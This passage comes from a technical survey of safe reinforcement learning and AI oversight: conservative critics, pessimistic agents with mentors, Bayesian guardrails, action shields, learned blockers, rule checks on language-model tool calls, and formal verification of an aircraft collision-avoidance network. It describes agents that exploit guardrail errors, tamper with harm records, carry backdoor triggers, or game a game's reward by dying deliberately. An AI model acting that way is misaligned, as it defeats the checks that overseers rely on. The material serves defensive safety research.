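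However, caution about untried actions doesn't protect against the rare consequences of familiar ones. Suppose the record contains 10,000 trips at 65 mph through residential streets, with no injuries. If the policy speeds as often as the drivers in the record did, the penalty for speeding is zero. The method helps with catastrophes mainly when the people who produced the record avoided the dangerous action. Researchers are still refining conservative offline learning, for example in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026).

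### Overestimating the chance of failure

A penalty on value treats a catastrophe like any other loss of reward. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead reverses the sign of the penalty and applies it to the probability of failure. The result is a *safety critic*, a network that tends to overestimate how likely an action is to end in failure. Before each step, the agent draws actions from its policy, up to 100 times, until it finds one whose estimate is below a threshold. If none is, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

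They prove that after each update, with high probability, the policy's chance of failing in an episode is at most

*χ* + *ζ* − Δ/(1 − *γ*) + √(2*δ*) · *γ* · *η*/(1 − *γ*)².

Here *χ* is the failure probability that the designers allow, *ζ* is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is how much the critic overestimates danger on average. The last term accounts for changes to the policy since the last measurement. In that term, *δ* limits the size of each change, and *η* is the largest difference in danger between the new and old policies in any situation.

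This bound can be too loose to use. The experiments used *γ* = 0.99 and *δ* = 0.01, and the only value of *η* that Bharadhwaj and colleagues could guarantee in advance was 2. With these values, the last term is about 2,800, far above the maximum probability of 1. Cancelling it would require an overestimate Δ of about 28, but the critic's estimates can't exceed 1. For the last term to be below 1%, *η* would have to be below about 7 in a million.

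The experiments were more encouraging. In five simulated tasks, such as steering a car around traps and making a four-legged robot walk, the method led to up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods and performed the tasks about as well or better. But the main comparison allowed a failure rate of 3%, or three million failures in 100 million episodes. Even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the allowed rate to zero, the agents failed quite a few times early in training, before the critic had learned what was dangerous.

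The critic learns from those failures, so the method is unsuitable by itself for a catastrophe that must not happen even once. In one experiment, though, the researchers gave the critic 1,000 driving situations already labelled safe or unsafe, and the car failed much less often during training. A catastrophe detector that can classify invented situations, like the one in Christiano's model, could supply such labels without anyone getting hurt.

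### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that needs neither failures nor labels. The agent starts with a large collection of *world models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any series of actions. It gives each model a starting probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. To choose a plan, it takes models in order from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share *β*. It then values each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and follows the plan with the highest value.

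Suppose there are three models and two actions:

| World model | Probability | Value of risky action | Value of safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 10 | 3 |
| Second | 0.09 | 10 | 3 |
| Third | 0.01 | −500 | 3 |

The expected value of the risky action is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so an ordinary agent takes it. An agent with *β* = 95% keeps the first two models, which together cover 99%. The worst value either gives the risky action is 10, so this agent takes it as well. An agent with *β* = 99.5% has to keep all three models. The risky action's worst value is now −500, and the agent plays safe. (Cohen and Hutter measure value from 0 to 1. Adding 500 to every value in the table and dividing by 510 converts it to their scale without changing any of these choices.)

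The example also shows how a pessimistic agent can be more reckless than an ordinary one. If the third model predicted −5 million instead of −500, the ordinary agent would refuse the risky action. The agent with *β* = 95% would still take it, because it ignores the third model. A pessimistic agent takes a catastrophe into account only if *β* is high enough to keep the model that predicts it.

An agent this cautious might never try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf. At each step the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, favouring likelier models, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's estimated value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action for that step. The mentor also chooses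 if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of asking for help falls to zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

### Events that have never happened before

Their main safety result concerns *unprecedented events*. Let *E* be any event that a computer could recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. Nobody has to know what *E* is or write down a definition of it. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

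1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*,

where *w* is the starting probability of a "doom model" that matches the real world until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The mentor may still cause *E*. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The collection contains a doom model for every such event.
2. Until *E* happens, the doom model and the true model predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can make one less likely relative to the other.
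3. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below where it started, so the same goes for the doom model's.
4. If *β* is close enough to 1, the agent therefore always keeps the doom model. Any plan that would cause *E* at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

This is one of the few results that apply directly to a catastrophe absent from all the agent's data. It assumes that the true world is in the collection and that real rewards never fall to zero. It also requires extreme pessimism. If the doom model starts with a probability of one in a billion, the agent must keep models that cover all but one part in 100 billion of the total probability to limit the risk to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over.

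The same argument applies to harmless events. Painting a particular door green also has a doom model, and if that model is as probable as the one for a real catastrophe, the agent will avoid both. A simpler event generally has a more probable doom model, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid a complicated catastrophe will also refuse to be the first to do most simple things. Once the mentor has painted the door, the agent can do it too. But if the mentor ever causes one kind of catastrophe, the theorem no longer protects against another of that kind.

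### When an agent can stop asking

An agent that asks for help at every step is as safe as its mentor but saves the mentor no work. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can ask less and less often without becoming dangerous.

Their agent faces *T* situations and in each one either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Its payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and its objective is the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Most learning theory uses the sum or average instead. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has an average payoff of 99.9%, but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues want the gap between the mentor's overall chance of survival and the agent's to shrink to zero as *T* grows, while the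 share of steps on which the agent asks for help also shrinks to zero. The agent never observes its payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

To learn anything from those answers, it must be able to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's answer for situation *x*′ in situation *x* adds a risk of at most

*L* · (distance between *x* and *x*′)

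for some constant *L*. They call this *local generalization*.

Asking a mentor for help isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss has decided which. The other action carries a risk of catastrophe of up to one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. If the agent makes a million decisions and can ask the mentor 1,000 questions, it gets no answer about at least 9,000 of the sections. It has to guess there, so it makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. Its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000, while the mentor, who knows the safe action in every section, would certainly have survived.

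The agent could escape this trap by asking once in each section. But if it asks about a shrinking share of its decisions, someone can always set a longer test with enough sections to defeat it. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would.

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a fairly simple class, roughly one that an ordinary learner could master if mistakes were harmless. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, asks the mentor for help at random moments, and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the answer. This limits how many mistakes the agent makes. The algorithm also asks for help whenever its chosen policy recommends an action that the mentor has never taken in a similar enough situation, which limits how dangerous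 each mistake can be.

If *n* numbers describe each situation, and one ignores factors that grow more slowly, the bounds are

added risk over the whole run ∝ *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)),

share of steps with questions ∝ *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)).

A longer run has a lower total risk because the agent knows *T* in advance and asks more questions in total when the run is longer.

The bounds shrink very slowly. When one number describes each situation, halving the bound on the share of steps with questions takes 64 times as many steps. With ten numbers, it takes about 4.4 trillion times as many, and halving the risk bound takes about two million times as many. The agent may do better than its bounds, but a language model describes each situation internally with thousands of numbers.

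Local generalization is also a strong assumption for the failures that are hardest to test for. Two prompts might differ only in a year or a tag and still need opposite decisions. The assumption then holds only if the distance measure places them far apart. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply the distances, so the agent would ask for help only if the detector registered the difference.

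Their model also leaves out lasting effects. The agent's actions may influence which situation comes next, but the analysis compares the agent with the mentor only on the situations the agent met. It therefore does not penalize an agent for getting into a position where the mentor would also have failed. Plaut and colleagues pose as an open problem whether an agent with a single life, in a world where some actions are irreversible, can do nearly as well as possible while asking for help less and less often.

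### A guardrail made of plausible theories

A separate check on an agent's actions can also be pessimistic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action just before the agent takes it and rejects the action if the risk is too high. Nobody has to search for dangerous inputs in advance, since the guardrail checks only the situations that arise. Unlike many methods for blocking unsafe actions, it doesn't need a known model of the environment.

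The guardrail ranks its theories of the world by probability, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. For each theory, it adds up the probabilities of that theory and all the more probable ones, and it keeps the theory if its own probability is at least a fraction *α* of that total. If three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, their fractions are 100%, about 9% and 1%, so *α* = 5% keeps the first two and *α* = 0.5% keeps all three. The guardrail then finds the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts and compares it with a limit *C*.

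Suppose *C* is 1%, and only the third theory predicts any chance of harm from an action, which it puts at 50%. The average prediction is 0.01 × 50% = 0.5%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. The cautious guardrail with *α* = 0.5% would reject it.

Let *p* be the starting probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* is below *δ* · *p*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the highest prediction is never lower than the true risk, for any action at any time. If *p* is one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, *α* has to be below one in 100 million, so the guardrail would have to consider some very improbable theories.

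The experiment used a small game with ten actions and up to 25 steps. The agent earned points, but any reward above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the game. This rule was meant to represent cases where what the user wants conflicts with safety. There were 1,024 possible theories about which actions gave high rewards, so the computer could evaluate all of them.

With *α* close to 0, the guarantee was strong, but the guardrail rejected almost every action. This kept explosions rare but left the agent with few points, so the guardrail was nearly useless in this game. With *α* close to 1, it rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At values in between, it had no clear advantage over a simpler guardrail that used the average prediction. The two performed similarly, though the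 simpler one sometimes allowed more points and fewer explosions.

Another guardrail in the test used the true theory and still allowed many explosions when *C* was 10%. *C* limits the risk of each action, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 100 million actions would require a limit of about one in ten billion per action.

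Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts actual harm, and another predicts only what the recording system will report. Both fit the data equally well until the recording system first fails, so a cautious guardrail keeps both. If the first theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. As with Cohen and Hutter's doom models, caution helps because no available evidence could rule out the more pessimistic theory.

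### Mentors, hypotheses and computing power

Methods that rely on a mentor are only as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, and they suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. Even a very safe mentor's small risks add up over millions of answers.

The mentor's job is easier in one respect than that of a supervisor who approves the agent's plans, because the mentor only has to act safely. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, but is very unlikely to carry one out by accident. But relying on a mentor works best for tasks people can already do. An agent that designs new medicines or runs a power grid faster than any operator could react will often need help with decisions for which no person has a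 safe answer ready.

The pessimistic agent and the guardrail also need the truth to be among their hypotheses. This requirement is as hard to check as Taylor's similar one, that a guess about catastrophes contain a grain of truth. Cohen and Hutter can meet it in theory by including every world model that a computer could run, but a practical system would have to use a much smaller collection. If the truth is missing, the probabilities may settle on whichever theory predicts the data best, which could still be wrong about a harm that has never occurred. For example, a model of traffic might predict ten million ordinary trips almost perfectly and still fail to predict the obstacle that causes a crash on the next one.

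Computing the probabilities is also difficult. The game had 1,024 theories because it had ten unknown yes-or-no facts. With 100 such facts, there would be about 10³⁰ theories, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference partly for this reason, but their algorithm has to compare every policy on a list of candidates. The list could contain up to about 10⁴⁶ policies for a class with a complexity of 10 on the standard scale and an approximation error of one in 1,000. Conservative Q-learning is easier to implement, with about 20 extra lines of code, but its guarantee is much weaker.

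Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the probabilities. That would make the guardrail fast enough to use, but the proof covers only exact probabilities, and the network's estimates will sometimes be wrong. They ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit those errors. An agent that keeps proposing harmful actions is likely to get one through eventually, like a person who keeps trying jailbreaks. Offline learning has the same problem, because a search for the action with the highest estimated value tends to find one whose value is overestimated.

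## Shields that block unsafe actions

If developers know how an agent's environment can behave and can state exactly what must never happen, a computer can work out in advance which actions are safe. A *shield* is a component outside the trained policy that uses this result to block or replace unsafe actions. The policy can be a neural network that nobody understands. Unlike the Bayesian guardrail described earlier, which uses many theories of the world, a shield of this kind assumes that one model of the environment is correct.

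*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build shields for agents that learn by trial and error. Developers supply a safety rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For example, G(level > 0) means that the water level in a tank is always above zero. They also supply an *abstraction*, a simplified model of everything the environment might do. It leaves out details that don't affect the rule and doesn't need probabilities.

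A program then treats the problem as a game that the agent plays against the environment and loses if it ever breaks the rule. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can follow the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the game in this region and blocks all others.

### Working backwards from a cliff

Suppose a car is driving along a straight road towards a cliff. Its state consists of its distance from the edge, in squares, and its speed, from 0 to 3. At each step the agent raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or leaves it alone, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. The rule is G(distance > 0). The program finds the winning region by elimination:

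1. Mark every state at or beyond the edge as lost.
2. Mark every state in which all the available actions lead to a lost state. At distance 1 and speed 2, for example, the car can slow only to speed 1, which takes it over the edge.
3. Repeat step 2 with the newly marked states included. At distance 3 and speed 3, braking takes the car to distance 1 at speed 2, which is already lost, and keeping the same speed takes it over the edge. This state is therefore lost too.
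4. Stop when a pass marks nothing new. The remaining states are the winning region.

| Speed | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | lost (first pass) | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | lost (first pass) | lost (first pass) | lost (second pass) | safe |

At distance 3 and speed 3, no action can save the car, even though it is still on the road and its brakes work. A filter that checked only the next step would let the car get into this state. The shield prevents this by forcing the car to brake earlier, at distance 6 and speed 3.

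The environment had no choices in this example. Suppose instead that a gust of wind can push a moving car one square further. The program has to assume that the gust comes at the worst moment, so the smallest safe distance at speed 3 rises from 4 squares to 6.

Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example of a 100-litre water tank. Once opened, the inflow valve lets in up to two litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds. To prevent an overflow, the shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

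### Offering safe actions or correcting the agent's choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that has already been trained, because the agent needs no input from the shield. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds interfere as little as possible, in the sense that they block an action only if, under the abstraction, it could lead to an unavoidable violation.

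The experiments tested shields on a simulated car, the water tank, the submarine game Seaquest and robots in two small grids. Building the shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less. No shielded agent broke its rule, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents also learned faster in most tasks, but in Seaquest the shield made no difference to the score.

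These cases are easy because a few facts are enough to decide what is safe. The number of states grows very quickly as the rule depends on more moving objects. One solution is to compute the shield while the agent is running, and only for situations it might soon reach. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did this for a two-player version of the game Snake and could look 17 steps ahead in under a second, but the computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

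### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield of the original kind blocks any action that might lead to disaster, however unlikely that is. In heavy traffic, it might never let a taxi pull out. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare the risks of the available actions. Let *r*(*a*) be the lowest risk of disaster that the agent can still achieve after taking action *a*, and let *r*\* be the value of *r* for the safest action. The shield permits *a* if

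*δ* · *r*(*a*) ≤ *r*\*.

With *δ* = 1 the shield permits only the safest action, and with *δ* = 0 it permits every action. With *δ* = 0.5 it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one.

In the main experiment, an agent learned to play Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behavior by observing them in small mazes, then built a shield that looked ten steps ahead. This took about six hours for the largest maze. The results cover 300 training games in each maze.

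| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield helped a lot, but even against one ghost the agent lost about one game in six. Against three or four, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep it from being surrounded. In a second experiment, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

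A more basic weakness is that *r*(*a*) assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. Suppose the safest action at every step carries a 0.1% risk of disaster and a tempting one carries 1%. Over ten steps, taking the tempting action once and the safest one nine times gives a total risk of about 1.9%, compared with 1.0% for always taking the safest. With *δ* = 0.5, the shield permits the tempting action. But it makes the same calculation at every step, so the agent can take the tempting action all ten times, for a total risk of nearly 10%.

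Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of bad choices could defeat the shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) confirms that such shields do not guarantee any limit on the total risk. It also proves that any shield that enforces a limit must interfere with at least one policy that already respects it.

The proof is a small example. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to room A or room B. Each room offers a harmless action and one that always ends in disaster, and the designers accept a total risk of 50%. A robot that would take the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would take it in both is certain to end in disaster. The shield operates in whichever room the robot has reached and has no information about what the robot would have done in the other. It must therefore either permit the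 disastrous action in both rooms, which fails to enforce the limit, or block it in at least one, which interferes with a robot that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues then built shields that do enforce a limit, but they also block some acceptable policies. The most flexible of these shields gradually permit more actions, using a record of situations the agent has met. That record may have to be very large.

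### Learning to block from a person

Often nobody has a model of the environment or a formal rule, but a person watching the agent can tell when it is about to do something terrible. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a neural network could learn to take over from that person. They used three Atari video games and chose an outcome in each to count as a catastrophe:

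- In Pong, the agent moved its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it shot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it lost a life on the first level.

One of the researchers watched a new agent play for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. They then trained a network, the *Blocker*, to imitate those decisions. It blocked an action even when the estimated chance of catastrophe was fairly low, much like Redwood's strict injury filter. The Blocker then screened the agent's actions for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

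In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the agent can die in many ways and can score more by dying at the right moment. Dying then makes it repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early Blocker worked for about 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise the danger there. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is 50 times lower than without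 oversight but still means one death every 10,000 frames.

They also estimated how much human labour the method needs:

time = seconds per decision × decisions per attempted catastrophe × attempts needed for training.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The second factor, 166, was low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. It rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them, and collecting the same 120 examples would then have taken about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, a person would have to watch for at least a year.

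Saunders and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by using agents that seek out catastrophes early on. All the catastrophes they studied could also be avoided at the last moment. A person who had to block an earlier move that makes a catastrophe inevitable, such as accelerating toward the cliff while still far from it, would need to understand the game much better.

### Whether the agent learns to be safe

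A shield can leave the agent with little reason to avoid danger. Suppose the agent accelerates towards a cliff and a post-posed shield brakes instead. If the training procedure credits the resulting reward to the agent's choice, the agent learns that accelerating near cliffs is fine. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the best policy may then include unsafe actions. Penalising the blocked action teaches the agent that the action was bad, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

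The Pong experiment supports this. Saunders and colleagues penalised the agent for every blocked action, yet after it had mastered the game it still attempted about one catastrophe in every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped when they turned off the agent's learning and made it always choose its preferred action. The likely explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old lessons while learning new ones. An agent that avoids a danger stops getting examples of it, so it gradually forgets the danger. At times the estimated probability of a catastrophic action rose from one in a billion to 30%.

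In the Snake experiments, an agent trained behind a shield won 96 of 100 games with the shield in place, while one trained without a shield won 54. But when the researchers removed the shield, the agents trained with it had no practice in avoiding crashes by themselves. They were less safe than agents trained without a shield, even if they had been penalized for blocked actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes agents as "overly reliant" on a shield that suddenly disappears, and proposes gradually lowering the probability that the shield operates at each step. The agent then starts to experience the results of its own mistakes. This is reasonable in a simulator, but where a single mistake could be catastrophic, it reintroduces the risk the shield was meant to prevent. Developers who keep the shield should plan for its failure, since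 a software fault could disable it and expose an agent that is more dangerous than one trained without a shield.

### Written rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a program that cancels an order. These calls have a fixed format, so software can check them before they run. The check can rely on recorded facts, whereas the text classifiers described earlier estimate what a passage means. Temporal logic works well for rules about the sequence of events, such as "Confirm the customer's identity before opening an order."

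In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Agent-C, a system that uses the record of earlier tool calls and a company's database to check whether each call a model proposes would break a rule. If it would, the model has to generate another. They tested the system on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Model and task | Obeyed all rules, without Agent-C | Obeyed all rules, with Agent-C | Completed task within rules, without | Completed task within rules, with |
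|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, shop | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |

In 17 further shop tests, the simulated customer asked for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude carried out the harmful action in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. With a smaller open model, Agent-C made ordinary tasks take 44% longer.

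The 100% figures follow from a proof that Agent-C releases only calls that comply with the rules. Kamath and colleagues judged compliance by the same company policies they had encoded, so the tests provide little evidence about harms those policies omit. Newer models probably break fewer rules than these two. But as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues, a better model only makes violations rarer, whereas a fixed check blocks a known violation every time it applies.

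Agent-C increased the number of completed tasks, partly because breaking a rule already counted as failing the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* finds that such checks help only if software can decide from the recorded state whether an action breaks the rule, if the tool would otherwise allow the violation, and if the tasks tempt the agent to commit it.

Shields can also make a system worse at safe tasks. *AgentSpec* (2025) applied handwritten rules to a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. The rules stopped it from carrying out any of them, but also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the perfect blocking rate applies only to dangers they already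 knew about.

In *Sapien* (2026), a model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, and the agent failed at most two extra tasks out of 20. Some policies were based on wrong guesses about what data the agent would find, or left out a tool that it needed. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks. These improved results on airline tasks, but in another benchmark, where a legitimate action could have exactly the same form as a harmful one, they cut the completion of legitimate tasks by up to 76 percentage points. If paying a supplier and paying a thief both look like a transfer to a new account, a rule about transfers has to allow both or block both.

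A shield can always keep an agent safe by stopping it from doing anything, but *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) calls such a shield "safe and useless". Its algorithm forbids one action at a time, choosing the one that gives the most safety for the freedom lost, until the estimated risk is within a set limit. The resulting shield always meets the limit, but it may not be the least restrictive one that does.

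Asking a language model to enforce the rules is more flexible but provides no such guarantee. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), agents that had not been given the policy made forbidden calls in over 98% of tests designed to provoke them. Including the policy in their instructions greatly reduced violations but still left many, and a separate model trained as a guard still let through about 8%. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes its model-based checker as a probabilistic aid that should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

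### What has to be right besides the policy

A shield is valuable because its guarantee holds for any policy. Even if a trigger activates a backdoor in the agent, the shield blocks the same actions as before, so nobody needs to find the trigger. This protection covers any harm that breaks the rule the shield enforces.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the agent wins automatically if the environment does something this model rules out, so the guarantee no longer holds after that. Suppose the program built the cliff shield without allowing for wind. The shield would let the car reach distance 4 at speed 3. If a gust then pushed the braking car one square too far, it would end up at distance 1 and speed 2, where it can't avoid the cliff.

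*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to replace the probabilities in a model with choices by an opponent. This protects against wrong estimates of how likely an event is, but not against leaving the event out. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes how to learn the model from experience, which prevents only some of the violations because the agent has to encounter a danger before the model can include it. For software agents, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the database that Agent-C relies on. If another employee cancels an order after the check but before the agent acts, the check may be out of date.

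The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield received the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would have to measure them. If a sensor on the car reports distance 4 when the true distance is 3, the shield can still let the car reach a fatal state, even if the shield and its model are correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) addresses this by treating sensor readings as uncertain and making actions less likely the more dangerous they seem. This method handles noise better, but the agent is then only probably safe.

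Finally, the rule has to cover the catastrophe. When *AgentSpec* had a language model write the rules, they caught 87% of risky programs, 96% of household hazards and five of eight traffic violations. Some rules protected only the files named in the examples. One didn't flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe, and another banned all pouring, even to water a plant. People can write better rules for hazards they know, and the next section describes how engineers did this for aircraft. A rule against the catastrophe Ziegler had in mind, AI systems taking control from humanity, is much harder to write, because no one has a list of recorded facts that software could use to identify actions that will help them do so.

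## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

A shield checks each action while an agent is running. Another approach is to prove, before anyone uses the trained network, that it obeys a rule on every input in a stated range. Researchers have done this for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for the computers certified for aircraft. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks as a possible replacement, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction, and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear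 of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of them had gone wrong, the failure rate could still have been as high as two in a million. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties that cover every encounter of a certain kind. One of these properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching fast. It applies when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying in almost the opposite direction at 960 feet per second or more, while the aircraft receiving the advice is flying at 980 feet per second or more.

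Proving this gives a worst-case guarantee, but only for that range of encounters. The requirement is also modest, because a network could meet it and still give its warning far too late. At those speeds, the aircraft would reach each other in under a second.

### How Reluplex looks for a violation

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It either finds one, which is a counterexample, or shows that none exists, which proves the property.

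Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It outputs the sum if it is positive, in which case the unit is *active*, and zero otherwise, in which case it is *inactive*. If the active units are known, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard procedure, can determine whether any input breaks the property. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, each either active or inactive, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

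A network with two units is small enough to work through by hand. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and its output is *y*:

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*.

Suppose the property is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Reluplex can split on whether the unit that computes *a* is active:

- If it is active, *x* is at least 0 and *a* = *x*. Then −*x* can't be positive, so *b* = 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
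- If it is inactive, *x* is at most 0 and *a* = 0. Then *b* = −*x* and *y* = −*x*, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds. Two units have four combinations of active and inactive, but splitting on one unit was enough because it also determined whether the other was active.

Now suppose the property is that *y* always stays below 0.5. Reluplex looks for an input with *y* ≥ 0.5. It treats the sum entering each unit as a separate variable, so let *p* = *x* be the sum that determines *a*, and *q* = −*x* the sum that determines *b*. It sets everything to zero and then repairs one inconsistency at a time:

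1. The output *y* is too low, so raise it to 0.5.
2. Now *y* no longer equals *a* + *b*, so raise *a* to 0.5.
3. Now *a* no longer equals max(0, *p*), so raise *p* to 0.5.
4. Now *p* no longer equals *x*, so raise *x* to 0.5. This makes *q* = −0.5, and *b* = 0 is still correct.

Everything is consistent, so *x* = 0.5 is a counterexample, which Reluplex has found without splitting. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it split on a unit only after repairing that unit five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

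### What the ACAS Xu proofs established

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
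| Other aircraft close, ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
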